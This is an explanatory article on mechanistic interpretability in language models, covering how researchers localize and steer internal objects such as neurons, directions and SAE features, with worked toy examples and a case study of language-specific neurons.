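# Locating and Steering: How Interpretability Methods Classify Interventions by the Internal Object They Target

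## The parts of a language model and how researchers locate and change them

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Its designers specify how it trains but not what it learns, so the design alone does not explain why a finished model refuses one request or answers another in the wrong language. The field of mechanistic interpretability looks for such explanations in the network's weights and the numbers it computes with them.

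Much of the applied work in this field has two steps, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 papers, calls localizing and steering. Localizing means finding which internal parts carry a piece of information or cause a behaviour. Steering means changing a chosen part to change what the model does. Localizing may guide steering, but it does not guarantee that steering will work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm it by experiment and still lack reliable control over the behaviour.

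### From a token to a prediction

Most of this research concerns the decoder-only transformer. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), this is the standard architecture behind the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, although OpenAI has not disclosed the designs of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a vector of fixed length that every layer reads from and adds to. Older models also add a code for the token's position at this point, while most recent ones encode position later, inside the attention computation.

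The model computes its next-word prediction from the stream at the last token, "is". Each layer has two blocks. The first, the attention block, moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads that run in parallel, each with two sets of weights. The query and key weights score the current token and every earlier one, and those scores determine how much each position counts. The value and output weights determine what the head copies from those positions. For example, one head might attend mostly to "France" and add a vector computed from the stream at that position to the stream at "is".

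The second is the feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a weight matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number separately through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a vector that it adds back to the stream. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "neuron" for one of this function's outputs. Each such neuron has an input vector, the pattern it responds to, and an output vector, which the block adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any single entry of an activation vector, so in some papers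 a "neuron" may be a coordinate of the residual stream.

If x is the stream entering a layer, the two blocks update it like this:

x_mid = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Paris" has one of the highest probabilities.

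The plus signs in the two update equations matter a good deal for interpretability. No block overwrites the stream, so the final vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and all the feed-forward blocks. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. The logit of "Paris" therefore splits into separate shares:

logit = share of the embedding + shares of the heads + shares of the feed-forward blocks

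Each share is the component's output multiplied by the "Paris" column of the unembedding matrix. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution, and it also works for single neurons.

Real models also rescale the stream before each block, an operation called layer normalization. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so the components' contributions don't simply add up. Researchers usually hold that factor fixed for a given input so that the contributions do add up. A component with a large share of the sum may still have little effect, since a later component may add a vector that cancels its contribution.

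### Activations, weights and interventions

The residual stream, the head outputs and the neuron values are all activations because the model computes them anew for each input. Weights are the entries of the matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Researchers have to reapply a change to an activation during each run, and the model returns to normal when they stop, whereas a change to the weights lasts until someone reverses it.

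To find out what depends on an activation, researchers change it and watch the output. Let o be the object they change, õ its new value, and F some number that summarises the output, such as the logit of "Paris". Zhang and colleagues define the effect of the intervention as

ΔF = F(with o set to õ) − F(with o unchanged)

Every later component recomputes its output from the changed value. Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the same result has the opposite sign in their notation.

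Researchers usually set an object's new value with one of four operations. Ablation sets the object to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching replaces it with the value it takes on another input, such as "The capital of Italy is". Scaling multiplies it by a constant. Adding a vector shifts it by a chosen amount along a chosen direction. Researchers can use the same operation to localize, such as ablating a head to measure ΔF, or to steer, such as ablating it to stop an unwanted behaviour.

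An invented model, small enough to compute by hand, shows how these parts work. Its stream has two coordinates, and the logit of "Paris" is the first coordinate. The embedding is (1, 0), and one attention head adds (2, 1). One neuron then applies ReLU to the second coordinate and adds three times the result to the first. The second coordinate is 1, so the neuron adds (3, 0) and the final vector is (6, 1). The logit is 6, of which 1 comes from the embedding, 2 from the head and 3 from the neuron.

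Ablating the head leaves the second coordinate at 0, so the neuron adds nothing and the logit falls to 1. The effect is ΔF = 1 − 6 = −5, although the head directly contributed only 2. The other 3 came through the neuron, which depended on the head.

| Change to the head's output | New output | Logit of "Paris" | ΔF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 6 | 0 |
| Ablation to zero | (0, 0) | 1 | −5 |
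| Patching in (0, 1) from another prompt | (0, 1) | 4 | −2 |
| Scaling by one half | (1, 0.5) | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Adding the vector (0, 2) | (2, 3) | 12 | +6 |

The last row shows that steering can work indirectly. The added vector's first coordinate is zero, so it contributes nothing to the logit directly, but it doubles the logit because the neuron responds to it.

Interventions are the best available evidence that a part matters, but they can overstate or understate its importance. Ferrando and colleagues point out that zeroing an object, or adding noise to it, can push the model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text. The output may then change because of general damage rather than any special role of the object. Replacing the object's value with an average, or with its value on another real input, reduces this risk. In some models, later components also compensate for a missing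 one, an effect called self-repair, so an important head can show a small ΔF.

Interventions are also slow, since each one needs its own run of the model. A common shortcut estimates an intervention's effect by multiplying the gradient, the rate at which F changes as the object changes, by the intended change. In the toy model, the gradient at the head's output is (1, 3), so the shortcut correctly predicts −5 for the ablation. For adding (0, −2), it predicts −6, but the true answer is −3 because ReLU stops the neuron at zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat gradients as a way to screen many candidates before testing a few with actual interventions.

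### Probing

A probe is a classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A researcher runs labelled examples, such as sentences with positive and negative sentiment, through the model, records the activation vector at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the label from that vector. Training the probe does not change the model. If the probe does well on examples it has not seen, the label can be decoded from that layer. Repeating this at every layer shows where the label is easiest to decode.

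Probes take little compute, but the map they produce does not establish where the model uses the property. Suppose the toy model's stream had a third coordinate that recorded whether the prompt was in English. A probe could read it perfectly, but ablating it would leave the logit of "Paris" at 6, because no later step depends on it.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials where a model chose the wrong answer from a set of candidates. A linear probe on the last layer's residual stream recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times the chance rate, so the residual stream contained information about the correct answer even though the model didn't choose it.

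A probe can also fail to narrow down which layers to target. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, a probe on the full activation vector scored 1.000 at all 32 layers. A probe restricted to a single vision–language direction narrowed the range only to layers 0 to 15. Interventions along that direction were much more selective, with the largest effect at layer 5.

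Changing an activation can also change a model's output when probes find little information in it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that represented the objects flipped the model's answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect, so choosing where to intervene by probe accuracy would have meant picking the wrong layer.

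A probe classifier with enough capacity may learn the task from its training examples instead of detecting information the model had already computed. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on randomised labels and seeing whether it does well on those too. A probe may also detect a correlated property instead of the intended one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe for grammatical category may be recognising individual words and getting the category right as a by-product.

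To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers usually follow the probe with an intervention. *Before the Choice* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues (2021) with separating this question from whether the information can be decoded, by removing the information and checking whether behaviour changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) applied the idea in finer detail to a probe for true and false statements. They split the probe's direction into features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations using a few active directions at a time, and ablated different groups of these features. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

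### Superposition and directions

Neurons seem like the obvious unit to search because the architecture already defines them. There is also reason to expect individual neurons to mean something, since the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such step. One could rotate its coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the model computes, so no single coordinate has a privileged meaning.

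Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. They are awkward to steer with because turning one off disrupts everything it contributes to.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. The two negative values are interference, and ReLU sets them to zero, so the readout is exact. If all three features are active at equal strength, the vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no active features. Superposition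 therefore works best when features are rare and seldom occur together.

Superposition also complicates probing. In another of their examples, a single number represents two features by storing the first minus the second. As the features become rarer, a readout with ReLU approaches perfect recovery of both, but the best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either. So a linear probe can score poorly even when the information is present.

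Researchers have not settled how much superposition occurs in large language models. Elhage and colleagues showed it in small ReLU networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but said it was very unclear what would carry over to real models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because they can occur without it. For example, if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap.

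The natural unit is a direction in activation space, generally a weighted mix of many neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as such a direction. If so, projecting an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction shifts the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers only some. Successful linear probes and steering experiments support the weak version. Barez and colleagues cite features that spread over several interacting subspaces and computations that depend on nonlinear steps as evidence against the strong version.

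Even where the hypothesis holds, steering along one direction also changes the readings along any directions that overlap with it. In the three-feature plane, adding one unit along the first direction raises the first reading by 1 and lowers each of the other two by one half.

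## What counts as an interpretable object

An interpretable object is any part of a model that a method can single out, describe and intervene on. It could be the output of a whole layer, one number in that output, or a direction that the model's design doesn't specify. A researcher has to decide which kind to look for before searching the model.

Few candidates meet all three requirements well. A layer's output is easy to isolate and overwrite, but it carries too much information for a short description. A neuron is just as easy to isolate and change, but a polysemantic one has no single meaning to describe. A direction may match one concept closely, but researchers have to find it first. Mueller and colleagues also warn that the plain-language labels researchers give neurons and learned features often cover inputs that don't activate the object and miss inputs that do.

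### Objects taken from the architecture

Zhang and colleagues follow the model's architecture from input to output and add one kind of object that researchers learn afterwards. Their table has six groups:

- Token embeddings: the embedding matrix and the vector it supplies for each token.
- The residual stream: its state before each layer and between the layer's two blocks.
- Attention: each head's query, key, value and output weights, its attention scores and its output, along with the output of the whole block.
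- The feed-forward block: its two weight matrices and its output.
- Neurons: the activation of each hidden unit in the feed-forward block, with the weights that lead into and out of it.
- Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features: directions that a separate network learns from the model's activations, usually 16 to 128 times as many as the stream has coordinates.

The table lists both weights, such as an attention head's output matrix, which can be edited permanently, and activations, such as the head's attention scores, which can only be edited temporarily.

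The list describes dense decoder-only transformers, in which every token passes through the same blocks. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating those blocks, and the decisions that route tokens to them, as interpretable objects too.

### Six ways to find an object and three ways to change it

The same survey divides localization into six methods. "Causal strength" means how well a result supports the claim that the object causes the behaviour.

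| Localizing method | What the researcher does | Causal strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude analysis | Ranks objects by how large their values are or how often they are active | Correlational | Low |
| Vocabulary projection | Multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding matrix and reads off the top-scoring tokens | Correlational | Low |
| Probing | Trains a classifier to predict a label from an activation | Weak | Medium |
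| Gradient detection | Scores objects by how fast the output changes as they change | Moderate | Medium |
| Causal attribution | Ablates or patches an object and measures the effect on the output | Strong | High |
| Circuit discovery | Scores or tests the connections between objects and keeps those the behaviour needs | Strong | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgements rather than measurements on a common test. The authors also describe probing more favourably in the text than in the table, since the text groups it with gradients as a practical middle ground.

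Magnitude analysis is the simplest of the six methods. Galichin and colleagues (2025), for example, looked for SAE features involved in reasoning by ranking features on how strongly and how often they were active around words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". A high rank shows that a feature is active near those words, but a later layer may cancel its contribution. The ranking also misses any object that the chosen texts don't activate.

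Vocabulary projection needs no labels or training. It treats an intermediate vector as the final one and computes which tokens the model would then predict. This assumes that the model uses the same coordinates throughout, which is often reasonable for the residual stream but less reliable for vectors inside a block.

Integrated gradients refines gradient detection by averaging the gradient along the path from the old value to the new one. In the previous section's toy model, the plain gradient predicted that adding (0, −2) to the head's output would change the logit by −6, but the true change was −3. The neuron's input falls from 1 to −1 along that path. The gradient is 3 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1.5, and 1.5 × (−2) gives the correct change of −3. In a real model, researchers approximate the average from points along the path, and each point requires another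 gradient computation.

Not every method works on every object. Probes usually read a whole vector, such as the residual stream or a head's output. Vocabulary projection needs a vector the same length as the residual stream, so it works on a neuron's output weights or an SAE feature but not on a table of attention scores. Gradients can be computed for anything the output depends on smoothly, including weights, whereas causal attribution mostly targets activations. Circuit discovery looks for connections, which Zhang and colleagues do not list as objects.

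For steering, the survey has three methods:

| Steering method | What the researcher does | Strength | Side effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude manipulation | Zeroes, replaces or scales an activation | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Vector arithmetic | Adds a multiple of a vector to an activation or to weights | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Targeted optimization | Trains or edits a chosen subset of the weights | High | Low | High |

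Vector arithmetic turns an activation or weight vector z into z + αv, where the researcher chooses the number α. The vector v can be the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. It can also be the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original model's weights, and adding it then transfers what the model learned during fine-tuning.

Targeted optimization changes the weights θ to

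θ′ = θ + M ⊙ Δθ

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and the mask M is 1 for weights that may change and 0 for the rest. Training picks the change Δθ to minimise a target loss, which measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour, plus a preservation loss, which measures how far it has drifted elsewhere.

The preservation loss helps explain the "low" rating for side effects, but the rating depends on the mask covering the right weights. Zhang and colleagues say that if the mask misses the mechanism, training may fall short, shift the behaviour to other objects or produce brittle side effects. Polysemantic activations cause problems for amplitude manipulation, and overlapping directions cause problems for vector arithmetic, but the two methods have identical ratings.

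### Objects sorted by how researchers can search for them

Mueller and colleagues call their objects mediators, which are intermediate steps that carry an input's effect to the output. They classify a mediator by how large it is, whether it lines up with single neurons, and whether it is already part of the model or has to be learned. Zhang and colleagues instead classify an object by the component it belongs to.

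An object's size largely determines how many there are to test. A model has few enough layers that even a slow method can test each one. But these tests reveal little about how a layer encodes information, and changing a whole layer often affects behaviour the researcher did not mean to touch. A model has more attention heads than layers, but far fewer heads than neurons. A head's output is still a vector, so most heads also have several functions.

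The question of alignment depends on the survey's broad use of "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector. An object is basis-aligned if it consists of one or more of those coordinates exactly as the model computes them. A direction usually isn't. To read one, a researcher computes a weighted sum such as

d = α·a₁ + β·a₂ + … + b

where a₁ and a₂ are neuron activations. The coefficients α and β and the offset b are not in the model, so someone has to estimate them.

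The type of object limits how researchers can search for it. An activation vector with 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 single neurons, and a researcher can ablate each in turn. Those neurons form 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible sets, a number with 1,234 digits, which is too many to test, so researchers use greedy searches or train a mask that selects a set. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers have to search for them by optimization.

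A supervised search for directions starts from labels or a hypothesis about how the model works, so it can miss a representation that nobody thought to look for. Li and colleagues (2023) assumed that a model trained on the board game Othello recorded each piece as black or white. Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found that it recorded pieces as "mine" or "the opponent's", so the labels for black and white switched with every turn.

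Unsupervised methods such as SAEs don't need such a hypothesis. They search the continuous space once, during training, and return a long but finite list of features that researchers can test one at a time, as they would neurons. But an SAE doesn't reconstruct the activations perfectly, nobody knows the true features to check it against, and researchers may need to retrain it after substantially fine-tuning the model.

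Some concepts need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models can represent the days of the week as seven points around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. No single direction captures that arrangement, because every day has to sit between two others. Mueller and colleagues consider nonlinear objects underexplored because most current methods look for linear ones.

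| Object | In the table of Zhang and colleagues? | Basis-aligned, according to Mueller and colleagues? | How researchers search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | Yes | Not covered as a separate type | One token at a time |
| Output of a layer or block | Yes | A whole vector of neurons | Test every one |
| Attention head | Yes | Yes | Test every one |
| Single neuron | Yes | Yes | Test every one |
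| Set of neurons | No | Yes | Greedy search or a learned mask |
| SAE feature | Yes | No | Train the SAE, then go through its list |
| Other direction | No | No | Learn it, usually from labelled examples |
| Subspace | No | Usually no | Learn it, usually from a hypothesis |

Mueller and colleagues don't rank these objects, because the best choice depends on the purpose. Testing every head or layer may be enough to find roughly where something happens. A researcher with a specific hypothesis about an intermediate step can search for the subspace that represents it, while one without a hypothesis might begin with unsupervised features.

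*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) classifies methods by whether they observe a model or intervene on it, rather than by the object they target. This makes the type of evidence clear, but it puts ablating a neuron and ablating a direction in the same class, even though the two can have very different effects on the same activation.

### Ablating a neuron and ablating a direction

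Take an invented activation made of two neurons that stores two concepts. The first concept has the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) and the second has w = (0.8, −0.6). Both directions have length 1 and they are at right angles, so they don't interfere with each other. If the first concept is present with strength 5 and the second with strength 2, the activation is

5u + 2w = (3, 4) + (1.6, −1.2) = (4.6, 2.8)

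We measure a concept's strength by multiplying the activation by the concept's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. For u, this gives 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 2.8 = 5.

Suppose a researcher wants to remove the first concept and leave the second alone. They could ablate a neuron, or they could remove the component along u by subtracting u multiplied by its reading.

| Intervention | Activation afterwards | Strength of u | Strength of w |
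|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4.6, 2.8) | 5 | 2 |
| Zero the first neuron | (0, 2.8) | 2.24 | −1.68 |
| Zero the second neuron | (4.6, 0) | 2.76 | 3.68 |
| Remove the component along u | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 | 2 |

Zeroing the first neuron leaves nearly half of the unwanted concept in place and reverses the sign of the other concept. Zeroing the second neuron does no better. Removing u's component changes both neurons, but it removes all of the intended concept and nothing else.

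The cleaner result can still put the model in an unusual state. If the two numbers were ReLU outputs, which can't be negative, the second neuron could never reach −1.2 without intervention, and later layers would receive a value that never occurred in training. Residual stream coordinates have no such lower limit.

The direction also has to be accurate. Suppose the researcher estimates it as (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8), an error of about 16 degrees. The reading along the estimated direction is 5.36, and removing that component leaves (0.312, −0.416). The strength of u falls to about −0.15, but w also drops from 2 to 0.50. A researcher who checked only u would think the intervention had worked and miss the drop in w.

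Overlap between concepts causes a similar problem even when the estimate is perfect. Let the second concept have the direction v = (1, 0) instead of w. Its overlap with u, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, is 0.6. An activation of 5u + 2v equals (5, 4), and its reading along u is 6.2, of which 2v contributes 1.2. Removing 6.2u leaves (1.28, −0.96). The reading along v is now 1.28, which is 36% less than the 2 it would be without the first concept.

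That percentage is the square of the overlap, 0.6² = 0.36, so it does not depend on how strongly either concept is present. The researcher could avoid the loss by subtracting exactly 5u, but can't tell from the reading of 6.2 that the true strength was 5. Since v is also the axis of the first neuron, zeroing that neuron to remove v would likewise take away 36% of u.

### Where the classifications disagree

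The two surveys define a neuron differently. Zhang and colleagues define it as the pair of weight vectors that lead into and out of a hidden unit in the feed-forward block. Under this definition, one can steer a neuron by changing its activation for one run or by permanently changing its weights. Mueller and colleagues use a broader definition that also includes coordinates of the residual stream, which have no weights of their own in this sense. They acknowledge that their common notation hides differences between neurons in different locations.

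The reason for expecting single units to be meaningful applies to the hidden units of the feed-forward block but not to the residual stream's coordinates, so two papers that report "neuron-level" results may be about different kinds of objects.

Zhang and colleagues give directions no row of their own, although most of the residual-stream steering they catalogue adds a vector along one. They treat the direction as part of the method, the v in z + αv, and the residual stream as the object. Yet they give SAE features a row, even though an SAE feature is also a vector with the same number of dimensions as the stream. Mueller and colleagues class both steering directions and SAE features as directions that differ in how researchers find them. Their treatment seems more useful for predicting side effects, since the overlap calculation above is the same whether u came from labelled prompts or from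 an SAE.

Researchers use ablation both to localize and to steer, so Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose. That distinction can be slight, as in their discussion of Tang and colleagues (2024), who studied neurons specific to particular languages. Zhang and colleagues first cite the masking of those neurons as evidence that language-specific regions exist, and later cite zeroing them as a way to switch the output language. When a paper uses one ablation for both purposes, on the same prompts and with the same measure, successful steering adds no independent evidence that the researchers found the right place.

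### Site, transformation and token position

More recent accounts describe a steering method by several separate choices, including the object it targets. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews 116 works and groups methods by what they edit, from the documents in the prompt to the decision whether to answer. For steering inside the model, Huang argues that a fair comparison must also state how the researchers identified the feature, how they transform it, and at which layers and token positions they do so.

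The two-neuron example shows why the transformation needs its own entry, since two interventions with the same object and direction can give different results when the input changes. On the activation 5u + 2w, adding the fixed vector −5u and removing the component along u both leave 2w. On an input where the first concept is absent and the activation is just 2w, removing the component changes nothing, but adding −5u pushes the reading of u down to −5.

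The same point makes amplitude manipulation harder to distinguish from vector arithmetic. An SAE rebuilds an activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's current strength. If a feature has strength 2 and a researcher triples it, the sum changes by 4 times the feature's direction. Adding that vector directly would have the same effect on this input. But when the feature is inactive, tripling its strength does nothing, while adding the fixed vector still changes the activation.

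Token position matters because later tokens attend to earlier ones. A shift applied only to the prompt can still affect the answer this way, while a shift applied to each new token acts again at every step. Huang therefore separates interventions on the prompt from those on the text the model has already generated.

Huang also treats the preparation a method needs as a separate matter. Researchers may subtract one example's activations from another's, average over many labelled contrasts, or fit a probe to choose which attention heads to change. All three can end by adding a vector while the model runs, but they require different data, so anyone reproducing the result needs to know which one the researchers used.

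Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, classify steering slightly differently, by the assumed geometry of concepts, the site of the intervention and the procedure for computing it. Their own method is hard to classify by a single object. They train small additions to the query, key, value and output weights of the attention blocks and then keep them fixed. Because attention depends on the surrounding tokens, the same weight change shifts the residual stream differently in different contexts. Zhang and colleagues would class this as targeted optimization of attention weights, but Jafari and colleagues describe steering as an intervention in activation space and assess their method partly by comparing the shift it produces with a fixed direction.

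### Which objects go with which steering methods

The appendix to the survey by Zhang and colleagues tags each paper with an object, a localizing method and a steering method. Among the papers on safety and reliability, vector arithmetic is the steering method for 16 of the 19 that target the residual stream, 3 of the 7 that target SAE features and none of the 5 that target neurons. A hand count of the whole appendix, which may be off by an entry or two for the residual stream, gives a similar pattern:

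| Object | Entries | Amplitude manipulation | Vector arithmetic | Targeted optimization | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 84 | 11 | 49 | 6 | 18 |
| Neuron | 35 | 19 | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| SAE feature | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention | 36 | 19 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Feed-forward block | 12 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Attention and feed-forward together | 37 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| Token embedding | 11 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

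The authors assigned the tags themselves, giving each paper one primary tag of each kind even when it uses several objects or methods. Some papers appear under more than one application, so there are more entries than papers.

The definitions explain part of this pattern. A neuron's activation is a single number with no direction to move along, so it is unsurprising that no neuron entries are tagged as vector arithmetic. The residual stream count is high partly because the table has no row for directions, so papers that steer along one must be listed under another object. The SAE counts depend heavily on convention. Scaling a feature and adding its direction are nearly the same arithmetic, yet 15 tags are for amplitude manipulation and 3 are for vector arithmetic.

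The purpose of the work also affects the choice of object. Seven of the 11 residual-stream entries under amplitude manipulation concern faster inference, where one common approach is to skip layers that contribute little. Of the four residual-stream entries on fairness and bias, three use amplitude manipulation and none uses vector arithmetic. Eight of the 13 neuron entries under targeted optimization come from work on more efficient training. Software may also influence the choice. Mueller and colleagues point out that TransformerLens, a widely used library, has built-in support for changing neurons, heads and layers, which encourages researchers to study those objects.

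The localizing tags vary with the object too. Magnitude analysis accounts for 17 of the 18 SAE entries and 22 of the 35 neuron entries, while 23 of the 27 probing entries concern the residual stream. So for SAE features, the main evidence for where to intervene is usually what Zhang and colleagues rate as correlational. In papers that rely on this evidence alone, the steering experiment is also the first causal test of whether the chosen feature matters.

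## Neurons that control a model's output language

In a widely copied attempt to steer a model's output language, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024, *Language-Specific Neurons*) searched the feed-forward blocks for neurons that fire on text in one or two languages and rarely on the rest. They then zeroed or raised those neurons' activations to see whether the model lost or gained the language.

### Scoring a neuron by the languages it fires on

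Tang and colleagues call their score language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They ran Wikipedia text through the model, 100 million tokens per language, and counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero. This gives each neuron one firing rate per language. Dividing the rates by their sum turns them into shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to one. The score is the entropy of those shares:

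H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

It is low when one language accounts for most of the firing and highest when all languages have equal shares.

Suppose a neuron fires on 50% of French tokens and 1% of the tokens in each of four other languages. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.54, gives a share of 0.926 for French and 0.0185 for each of the others. French contributes 0.071 to the entropy and each other language 0.074, for a total of about 0.37 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). A neuron with equal rates in all five languages would have an entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61 nats.

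Dividing by the sum discards how often the neuron fires overall. With rates of 0.05 and 0.001 instead of 0.5 and 0.01, the score is still 0.37, although the neuron doesn't fire on 95% of French text. Tang and colleagues therefore also required a neuron's rate to pass a threshold in at least one language. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all firing rates, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, so even the example neuron with a rate of 0.5 would fall just short. The neurons they kept make up about 1% of the total.

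The term "language-specific" is loose. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. In LLaMA-2 70B, the lists for seven languages have 34,527 entries in total but cover only about 23,000 neurons, an average of 1.5 languages per neuron. English has 836 entries, while every other language has between 4,980 and 6,154. Tang and colleagues suspect that English needs fewer specialised neurons because it dominated the training text.

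*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the score also depends on which languages the researcher includes. For example, a neuron that fires at a rate of 0.5 on both French and Spanish and 0.01 on three other languages has an entropy of 0.84. If the researcher leaves out Spanish, the entropy falls to 0.28 and the neuron appears specific to French. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes the method as highly dependent on its thresholds, and *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tries selecting from 1% to 5% of neurons.

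### Zeroing and raising the selected neurons

Tang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 in three sizes and BLOOM, a model trained on a more even mix of languages, and repeated the analysis on OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. They first measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Zeroing one language's neurons raised perplexity mainly in that language. When they used average activation values instead of firing rates in the score, zeroing the neurons affected other languages more.

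LLaMA-2 70B answered open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. A separate experiment measured how often the model answered in the desired language when that language's neurons were raised to their average activation on text in that language.

| Language | Grade, unchanged | Grade, random neurons zeroed | Grade, own neurons zeroed | Right language, unchanged | Right language, own neurons raised |
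|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 87% | 99% |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 73% | 90% |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 81% | 93% |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 60% | 97% |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 40% | 99% |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 79% | 100% |

Zeroing a language's own neurons lowered the grades by 0.96 to 1.84 points, while zeroing random neurons changed them by at most 0.26 in either direction. The selected neurons cluster in the first and last few layers, and Tang and colleagues do not describe drawing the random ones from the same layers, so some of the difference could come from which layers the neurons are in.

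Comparing one language's neurons with another's is a stricter test, because the same procedure chose both sets. Zeroing the Chinese neurons barely affected Vietnamese (3.70 to 3.64), but zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered French scores by 1.62 points, slightly more than the 1.50-point drop in Spanish. The edit is therefore fairly selective between distant languages but hardly selective between Spanish and French. However, *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) reports that Wang and colleagues (2024) found that similar languages may share few neurons in BLOOM.

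Some of these neurons may respond to a writing system more than to a language. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap, which Tang and colleagues attribute to shared characters. In their example of a damaged answer, the model replied to a question in Simplified Chinese with a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies the entropy score to both neurons and SAE features, and its title also emphasizes script over language structure.

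Raising the neurons' activations worked well for choosing the output language, especially Indonesian. The evidence that it improved the answers is weaker. Grades rose in five languages and fell in Vietnamese, but only the Spanish gain of 0.51 was clearly larger than the changes from zeroing random neurons. There was no control that raised random neurons. In a single example, Tang and colleagues also zeroed the Spanish neurons and raised the Chinese ones while the model answered a Spanish question, and it replied in fluent Chinese.

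### Why neurons are easy to change and hard to choose

Because a neuron's activation is a single number, researchers can zero, scale or fix it without training anything. They can also record the firing rates of all 2.29 million neurons in LLaMA-2 70B in a single pass over the text.

Zeroing each neuron in turn would take 2.29 million runs per prompt, and testing every pair would take about 2.6 trillion. Tang and colleagues thought most methods that test neurons directly required too much computation, so they chose about 5,000 neurons per language by firing rate and tested each group as a whole. Their results show that each group affects the output language, but not which neurons in it are responsible.

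Selecting neurons by firing rate is a form of magnitude analysis, so it provides only correlational evidence. In LLaMA models, the feed-forward block multiplies the output of each neuron's nonlinear function by a second number before applying the output weights. Tang and colleagues checked only whether the nonlinear function's output was positive. If the second number is close to zero, a neuron can fire on every French token and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

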